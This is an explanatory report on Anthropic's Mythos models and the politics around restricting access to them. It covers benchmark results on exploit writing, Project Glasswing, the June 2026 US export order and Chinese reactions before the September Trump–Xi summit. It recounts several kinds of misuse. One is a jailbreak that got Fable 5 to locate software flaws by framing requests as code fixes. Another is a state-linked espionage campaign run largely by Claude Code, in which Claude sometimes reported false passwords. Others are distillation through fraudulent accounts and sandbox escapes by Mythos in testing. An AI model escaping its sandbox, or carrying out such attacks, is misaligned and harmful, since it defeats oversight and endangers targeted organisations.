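# China's Worry over Anthropic's Mythos before the September 2026 Trump–Xi Summit

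## What Mythos is and why governments worry about it

On August 4, 2026, Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that officials in Beijing feared that Mythos, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, could be used as an offensive cyber weapon against China. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which retells Bloomberg's report, adds that the officials resented Anthropic for denying China access to the model even for ordinary use. Xi Jinping was due to meet Donald Trump in Washington on September 24.

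### From a flaw to an attack or a patch

Mythos is a line of large language models, AI systems that can hold a conversation, write software and, given the right tools, run that software and act on the results. It is one of the frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time. It is also a closed model, which means outsiders can use it only through Anthropic's service and on Anthropic's terms, so the company chooses its users and can cut them off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot take it back. Because Mythos is closed, a government that Anthropic does not serve cannot try it on its own networks and has to judge it from what others publish.

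The worry is about software flaws. Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider do things the owner never allowed. A vulnerability is called a zero-day when nobody who could fix it knows about it, so no patch exists.

Finding a software flaw means reading the code for a place where the programmer's assumptions fail, or feeding the program huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes, a technique called fuzzing. The finder then triggers the flaw on purpose to confirm that it is real. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), this proof of concept shows that someone can reach the flaw, but not whether an attacker could do harm with it. To do harm, the attacker needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the system do what its owner did not permit. Modern systems have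 several layers of defence, so an exploit often has to combine several flaws. The attacker then has to get the exploit to a real target, and usually has to move from the first machine to more valuable ones without setting off alarms.

A defender does much of the same work as an attacker, but then reports the flaw to the people who maintain the software. They write and release a patch, and users install it. The patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who has not yet installed it is exposed. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) notes that many companies take weeks or months to install patches.

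### The April release

Anthropic announced the first version, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026. The fullest account of its abilities comes from the company's own red team, which tests its models for dangerous skills. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash the machine. The search took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. In FreeBSD, a related system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave an attacker anywhere on the internet full control of certain servers, with no human help after the first request. Anthropic engineers without security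 training asked for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these skills. Carlini and colleagues attribute them to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which suggests that other developers pursuing the same gains will produce models with the same skills.

Outsiders could check little of this account at the time. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and instead published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports, which let it prove later that it had held them in April. The claim of thousands of serious flaws rested partly on the model's own severity ratings. Human contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues also reported that several thousand scans of the Linux kernel found flaws that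 a remote attacker could trigger, but that the model could not turn any of them into a working remote attack.

Anthropic decided against a general release for two reasons. Carlini and colleagues thought attackers might have the advantage at first if laboratories released such models carelessly, though they expect defenders to gain more in the long run, as happened with fuzzing tools. The company also said it lacked safeguards good enough to catch and block the most dangerous outputs.

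So Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders, under a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners were seven large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Broadcom), the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In the announcement, Anthropic also listed China with Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks, and argued that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology." By June 2, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of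 high or critical severity, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

### What the tests measured

Anthropic's most quoted comparison between Mythos Preview and its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, involves flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws and turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. According to a footnote, the test ran on a stand-in for the browser, without the sandbox that walls off a web page from the rest of the computer. An attacker would also have had to get through the sandbox.

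A broader test ran each model once at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from one (a simple crash) to five (full control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched targets.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It first used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute then tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete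 takeover, that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", built around industrial control systems.

In May the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an independent research group, identifies this stronger version as the one Glasswing members received in April, so the May numbers are the better guide to what those organisations had.

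The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for tripping an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once somebody had given it a way in. It declined to say whether the model could beat a well-defended system, which is the question that matters most to a government thinking about its ministries or power grid.

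Two academic benchmarks came closer to real conditions on the narrower skill of writing exploits. ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome and Edge. The model receives the flawed software and the patch, and must work up to running code of its choice with V8's sandbox switched on. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 21 of the 41. No other model succeeded on any under the same set-up, though one succeeded on two with its developer's private tooling. *ExploitGym* has 898 patched flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and other widely used programs. With two hours per task and some standard defences turned off, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit of the intended flaw on 157 tasks, and Opus 4.6 on 15. According to Epoch AI, *ExploitGym* estimates that only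 60–70% of these flaws permit such an exploit.

Coverage of the Bloomberg report included a much more alarming number. The Next Web, citing a "GovTech assessment", reported that Mythos chained hundreds of vulnerabilities together and wrote working exploit code at the first attempt more than 83% of the time. No such assessment appears to exist. The magazine *Government Technology*, known as GovTech, ran an opinion column, *The Arrival of Mythos*, which contains no such figure. Singapore's technology agency, also called GovTech, helped issue an alert about AI-driven attacks, but the alert was not a test of Mythos.

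The claim probably comes from CyberGym, an older benchmark of 1,507 historical flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it in Anthropic's own testing, and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. For each task, the model reads a description of a known flaw and gets one try at producing an input that crashes the program. It does not have to discover the flaw, chain it with others or take control of the program. On ExploitGym, a benchmark designed as a follow-up that does require a working exploit, Mythos Preview succeeded on roughly one task in six. The claim should be dropped because the 83% score, though real, is for a much easier task.

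Epoch AI's review is the best attempt at an overall assessment. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which tested exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide margin of error (three to thirteen months). The evidence that it is better at finding flaws is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Glasswing had also spent heavily on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

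### Why the same skill serves both sides

Developers mostly cannot remove a model's skill at attacking software while keeping its skill at repairing it, because defenders also use working exploits. Exploits show them which flaws to fix first and whether a fix has worked. In the FreeBSD case, Anthropic's researchers might have concluded from reading the code that a standard defence made the flaw harmless. Only the working exploit showed that the defence did not apply there. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used Mythos Preview through Glasswing, found that the model's reports had fewer hedges and clearer steps to reproduce each problem, which saved staff from chasing flaws that were not there. The same output would give an attacker most of what an attack requires.

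Whether the model helps defenders or attackers depends largely on who finds the flaws first. Anthropic says Glasswing is meant to give defenders "a head start". An organisation with access can search its own systems and fix flaws before anyone with a comparable model finds them. Patches to shared software eventually help everyone who installs them, including organisations outside Glasswing. Software that only outsiders use does not get this scrutiny unless they have a model of their own.

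The head start matters more as attackers speed up. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported Anthropic research in which Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours, a job that had previously taken weeks. Patching has not sped up to match. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), pancake, a programmer who maintains the code-analysis tool radare2 as a hobby, described receiving 372 vulnerability reports in one email from Anthropic's scanning service that autumn. The programmer had fixed everything a rival OpenAI tool found earlier in the year and spotted no false alarms in the new batch, which left one person to fix all 372.

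Officials outside China drew similar conclusions. Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, a bulletin from California's emergency services office, warned that such models could cut the time and expertise needed to turn a flaw into a usable attack. Tan (2026), in *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at STACK x Cybersecurity Conference*, told a Singapore audience that "Pandora's box has been opened." Some of these warnings may go beyond the evidence. TechCentral, a South African technology site, observed in May that security professionals and policymakers differed considerably on the extent of the threat. But a government can doubt the most severe warnings and still dislike others having a head start.

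### Later versions and who may use them

Anthropic has released four versions so far. Mythos 5 was the newest when Bloomberg published its report.

| Version | Release in 2026 | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7 | Project Glasswing participants |
| Mythos 5 | June 9 | A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, at first through Glasswing |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | Vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences |
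| Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply and gain approval |

The June release changed how the restriction works. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced a public model, Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. When a user asks Fable 5 about certain dangerous topics, a weaker model answers instead. Since then, Anthropic has relied on filters to keep the public from using Mythos-level hacking skill, and approved organisations get a version with some of those filters lifted. Mythos 5 was a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, scoring 36.7% against 29.2% on a test of complete simulated attacks that Epoch AI cites.

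Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covered the September versions, which kept the split between a public Fable and a restricted Mythos. On October 6 Anthropic reorganised access around its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers for security professionals, and moved Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier.

Government directives led Anthropic to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding vulnerabilities and, in controlled tests, less likely to break out of the closed environments in which testers run it (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Security organisations apply through the Cyber Verification Program, and biomedical researchers through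 a parallel programme for the life sciences (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

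## Anthropic's refusal to serve China, September 2025 to July 2026

Anthropic's terms of service barred people in China from using its models, but until September 2025 Chinese companies could get around this by signing up through a foreign subsidiary. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* cites Financial Times reporting that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were obtaining American technology this way. Anthropic closed the gap seven months before it announced Mythos.

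### The ownership rule of September 2025

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that it would stop serving organisations controlled through ownership from places where it does not offer its products, "like China, regardless of where they operate." The rule covers any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a place. A Singapore company with a 60% Chinese corporate parent therefore loses access. The rule does not consider nationality, so it does not cut off an American company's Chinese employees.

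Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese companies can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. It argued that they would find these demands hard to resist wherever they operated and whatever their staff wanted. A subsidiary using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, might build tools for the Chinese military. Anthropic also worried that such firms could copy its models and then compete with American and allied companies, a commercial concern as well as a security one.

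The Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) quotes an outside observer who called the move the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

### The espionage report of November 2025

Less than two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its commercial programming tool, to break into organisations' networks. It published an account two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful.

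Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of data to steal. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, which slowed the hackers down because they had to check its results. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the victims and the authorities.

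Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The published account gives no technical evidence for this and names no victims, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's judgement. It also does not explain how the group obtained its accounts. If the attribution is right, the case supports Anthropic's fear that the Chinese state would use its products against others. It also exposes a limit of the ownership rule, which cannot stop customers who lie about who they are.

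### The distillation accusations

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities. A lab sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, stores the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The lab doesn't need the stronger model's parameters, so ordinary customer accounts are enough.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the total. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* (2026), DeepSeek's questions targeted reasoning, while the other two labs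 concentrated on coding and using software tools.

Anthropic acknowledged in the same post that distillation is a common and legitimate way for developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) therefore asked how to distinguish theft from standard industry practice. Anthropic's complaint was that the labs had used false accounts and broken its terms of service and regional restrictions.

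The largest accusation came in June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a letter that Anthropic sent on June 10 to the two senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of running more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. The alleged number of exchanges is well over the February total for all three labs. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Gaining Illicit Access to Claude* (ICT Business, 2026) identifies Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, as the letter's author and lists the abilities the operators allegedly wanted: software engineering, reasoning by AI agents, and tasks that take many steps.

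The exchanges were with Claude, and Freifeld does not report that Alibaba gained access to Mythos. However, Anthropic argued that distillation would help China match the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner.

Spread evenly, 28.8 million exchanges come to about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily send. This may explain why such campaigns can run for weeks before anyone stops them. All the numbers come from Anthropic, which can see its own traffic, and neither Freifeld nor ICT Business gives evidence that outsiders could use to confirm the link to Alibaba. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much any Chinese model improved as a result.

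Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Chinese government did respond to a later accusation that Moonshot had distilled leading American models to build Kimi K3, released on July 16. The Next Web reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against developers who steal intellectual property, and that China's Ministry of Commerce threatened "all necessary measures" in response. The ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Anthropic had said much the same about distillation in February, so the dispute is over whether Chinese labs used American models without permission.

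### The request in Singapore

In April 2026, the month the alleged Alibaba campaign began, a Chinese think tank openly asked Anthropic for Mythos. The New York Times broke the story in May. According to Telecom Live's retelling, *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, a representative of the think tank approached Anthropic officials at a closed meeting in Singapore and pressed them for access. Anthropic refused. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, hosted the meeting as a "Track 2" dialogue, an unofficial exchange of the kind that often prepares the way for talks between governments.

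Officials at the White House National Security Council were alarmed by the request. American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved it. They may be right, since Track 2 meetings let a government test an idea without formally proposing it, but the claim rests on the word of unnamed officials. Some retellings did not distinguish between the Chinese government and the person who made the request, who came from a think tank. Semafor, for example, wrote that Anthropic had refused to give "Beijing" access.

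Anthropic was applying its existing policy. It did not offer its products in China, and it gave Mythos Preview only to organisations it had selected for Project Glasswing. No US export control covered the model at the time.

### Washington's order of June 2026

The Next Web wrote in August that Washington had "cut off foreign access entirely" in June. The order affected Americans too, and it lasted 18 days.

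On Friday, June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers, often in China. Lutnick's letter was broader. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. That included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because American export law can treat the release of controlled technology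 to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

He did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic announced the same day that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). On June 30, it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order had taken effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

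#### Whether China was the reason

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One, from a 2018 law, lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries including China and Russia. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) treated this second risk as the motive. But Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the letter. His use of a power that covers China is weak evidence of a specific Chinese threat, particularly because the order applied equally to Canadians.

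In public, officials cited a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had found that they could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws by asking it to read a program and fix it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, alleged that Amodei had called the problem minor and refused to fix it. Anthropic did consider it minor, and reported in its June 30 post that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The researchers had also obtained code that exploited one flaw, but Anthropic reported that every model it tested could produce that too, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, people in China could already do what had alarmed Washington.

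*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one anonymous source who said the White House imposed the limits partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

A second account concerned the expansion of Project Glasswing. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* relays a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic then gave access to about 50 more and took several days to name them. One was a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of links to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* credits Wired with identifying the company as SK Telecom. The White House asked Anthropic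 to withdraw SK Telecom's access days before the June 12 order, and Anthropic did so immediately. SK Telecom had seven employees in China and about $1.9 million in revenue there in 2024, though its parent group has large Chinese interests in semiconductors and energy. SK Telecom denied any ties to China.

The jailbreak is the better-supported trigger, since both Sacks and Anthropic described it on the record, but the SK Telecom case suggests that officials were already nervous about Chinese access when the jailbreak report arrived. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also attributes Washington's changes of course partly to anxiety about China, confusion about what the technology can do, and distrust between the government and the companies.

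#### The legal dispute and the retreat

Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. Mythos is a closed model, so its users never receive the model itself. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill that would let it regulate remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes an argument the government might make, that giving users access to a model amounts to giving them the technology because distillation lets them copy it through its answers. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

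On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the order. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities and remained unrestricted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On June 23, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

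The government backed down in late June. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as citing "significant progress" in talks with the company. The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 worldwide the next day, though its own terms still excluded China. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, and had promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and faster warnings about misuse. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations, and on June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government on access for Glasswing's other members, including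 foreign ones.

The company's decisions and the government's thus had different targets:

| Date | Who decided | Who lost or lacked access | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 2025 | Anthropic | Users in China, for all its models | Still in force in August 2026 |
| September 4, 2025 | Anthropic | Chinese-controlled companies anywhere, for all its models | Still in force in August 2026 |
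| April 2026 | Anthropic | The Chinese think tank that asked for Mythos | Anthropic kept Mythos to selected organisations |
| Early June 2026 | Anthropic, at the White House's request | SK Telecom, for Mythos | Anthropic complied immediately |
| June 12, 2026 | Commerce Department | All foreign persons, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted June 30 |
| June 12, 2026 | Anthropic, to comply with the order | Everyone else, for the same two models | Partly reversed June 26, ended July 1 |

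The June order had ended five weeks before Bloomberg reported Beijing's complaint on August 4. China was still excluded under Anthropic's own rules, so Chinese officials could resent the company as well as Washington.

### Amodei's case and the objections to it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, wants to keep both advanced chips and advanced models out of China. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that he publicly called for technology sanctions, particularly after DeepSeek surprised Silicon Valley with an advanced model. The Next Web quotes him calling China's ruling party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments.

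The two restrictions support each other. Developing a frontier model takes many advanced chips, so Anthropic favours export controls that would stop authoritarian governments from developing their own. A lab without enough chips can still close part of the gap by distilling someone else's model, which cutting off access is meant to prevent. The case depends on Anthropic's claim that the Chinese government can legally compel any company to hand over what it has. If that is true, selling to a harmless Chinese company carries some of the risk of selling to the Chinese military.

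Most people and companies in China that want to use Claude have no connection with espionage or rival AI labs, but the ban shuts them out too. Chinese officials made a similar complaint about Mythos, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Anthropic argues that a customer's good intentions do not help if the state can override them. That argument is weaker for uses such as an accountant's questions about spreadsheets, from which Chinese intelligence would probably gain little. Distillation is a stronger reason for the ban, because a lab can collect a model's outputs through accounts that look just like the accountant's. Anthropic would need a reliable way to tell them apart before it could safely serve the accountant and refuse the lab.

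Some Chinese users also get around the ban. Anthropic introduced the ownership rule because Chinese companies were evading the previous one, and by its own count Chinese labs then used nearly 50,000 fraudulent accounts. It published further findings about Chinese users in September 2026. Well-funded labs and state hackers, whom Anthropic most wants to stop, are the most likely to evade the ban, while law-abiding users comply. The ban can still hinder labs that rely on false accounts, since they can lose them at any time. Mythos is also much easier to guard than Claude, because Anthropic approves each organisation that uses it. The only report in June that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos came from Albergotti, who cited a single unnamed source.

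Anthropic also has money at stake. It had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing by June 2026, and investors will pay less for a company whose products rivals can copy cheaply. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, notes that Anthropic was asking the government for protection against distillation that existing export controls do not cover. But the ownership rule also cost it business. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible loss of revenue in the hundreds of millions. That is a real sacrifice, but it could also be a sensible price for protecting a company that investors valued at $183 billion when it announced the rule. Anthropic named foreign competition among its reasons from the start, so critics are right that the policy serves its interests, but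 this does not make the security argument wrong.

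## Beijing's first reactions, from the release of Mythos to the May summit

Chinese technology writers mostly accepted Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a set of translated reactions from April 2026, describes the mood as "slightly-grudging esteem" and found few vocal skeptics of the model's abilities. Some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI", but programmers there still like Claude Code.

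Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, was gloomier. It wrote that the industry had assumed leading companies would keep selling their best models to anyone who paid. If they stopped, trailing labs could no longer distil those models and would struggle even to learn how they worked. The writer compared Anthropic's position to collecting protection money, because the company could announce a danger and then choose whom to defend.

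China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC came closest to the complaint that Bloomberg would attribute to Chinese officials in August. Chinese banks, energy companies, hospitals and government offices run much open-source software, in which Mythos Preview had found serious flaws. According to IDC, members of Project Glasswing could learn of a flaw early and fix it, while Chinese companies stayed open to attack until they found it themselves. IDC overstated this somewhat, because patches to shared software also reach Chinese users, but China is at a disadvantage until they come out.

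### What officials said, and what others heard

Beijing at first treated Mythos as American hype or as a pretext for denying China access, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. By mid-May, according to Lee, Beijing worried that American companies would build powerful cyber tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecom networks, infrastructure and logistics exposed.

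State media also started out sceptical but later noted the model's "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities", according to The Economist's *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*. The change seems to have been under way by April 28, when The Unvarnished AI Gazette's *From scepticism to concern* (2026) summarised a South China Morning Post report that Chinese security experts were beginning to warn about Mythos.

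Chinese officials who spoke on the record mostly discussed subjects other than Mythos. On April 24, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called American accusations of intellectual property theft from AI labs "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). The White House had accused Chinese actors that month of distilling American models on an industrial scale, though the Los Angeles Times noted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this. In early May, the Communist Party's flagship journal complained of a Western "systematic ecosystem blockade", according to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*.

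The tone softened just before the summit. People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, named AI safety alongside climate change as a challenge shared by China and the United States. Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, wanted the two countries to "check brakes before setting off". Neither remark mentioned Mythos. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, reports both. Scholars were freer to name the model, and a May 13 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, cited it as a sign that general-purpose AI was advancing fast and that its risks had become a global problem.

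In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said his contacts had seen different reactions to Mythos from Chinese officials in private. Some had found officials playing it down as "just a new cyber thing" that they had under control. Others had found them "pretty shook" and eager to talk. Sheehan did not claim to know which view the Party leadership held.

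Both reports could be accurate, because the contacts dealt with different parts of the bureaucracy and Beijing had no settled position on dangerous AI. In 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, expanded the coverage of misuse and loss of control in their AI Safety and Governance Framework. That September, people involved told Sheehan that these risks were on the agenda but they had not yet formed a view of them.

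Former American officials described more alarm. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Joe Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought Beijing felt more urgency than before. But Remler was talking about engineers, some of whom had complained for months that they lacked computing power, and Sullivan had been out of government for more than a year. Lee's account of a gradual shift from doubt to concern fits the public record better than sudden panic does.

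### The talks of 2024

The two governments had tried to discuss AI before. Biden and Xi agreed to start talks when they met in Woodside, California, in 2023, and the first and only round took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, two American technology policy specialists, call the Geneva round a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials.

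According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the American delegation came to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese delegation came to get export controls lifted. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and quickly changed the subject to export controls.

The newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led China's delegation, but that the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator also took part. The two delegations differed mainly in who led them. Both governments called the talks constructive afterwards, though they issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects.

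Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this their first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI. The statement covered only the decision to use the weapons, but later descriptions sometimes make it broader. The Los Angeles Times, for example, wrote that the two countries had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, according to AI Safety in China. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that the Lima statement was a declaration, not a formal agreement, and that neither country made its own restraint depend on the other's.

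Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but the team showed little interest. Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety, as Julian Gewirtz, a former senior China official on the National Security Council, recalled on ChinaTalk.

### How Mythos reached the summit agenda

Gewirtz attributes the administration's change of mind to Anthropic's briefings on Mythos, which showed officials a working model rather than conjecture about future ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the leaders of the largest American banks to discuss the banks' vulnerabilities, came away alarmed, and told colleagues that the government should review new models before release.

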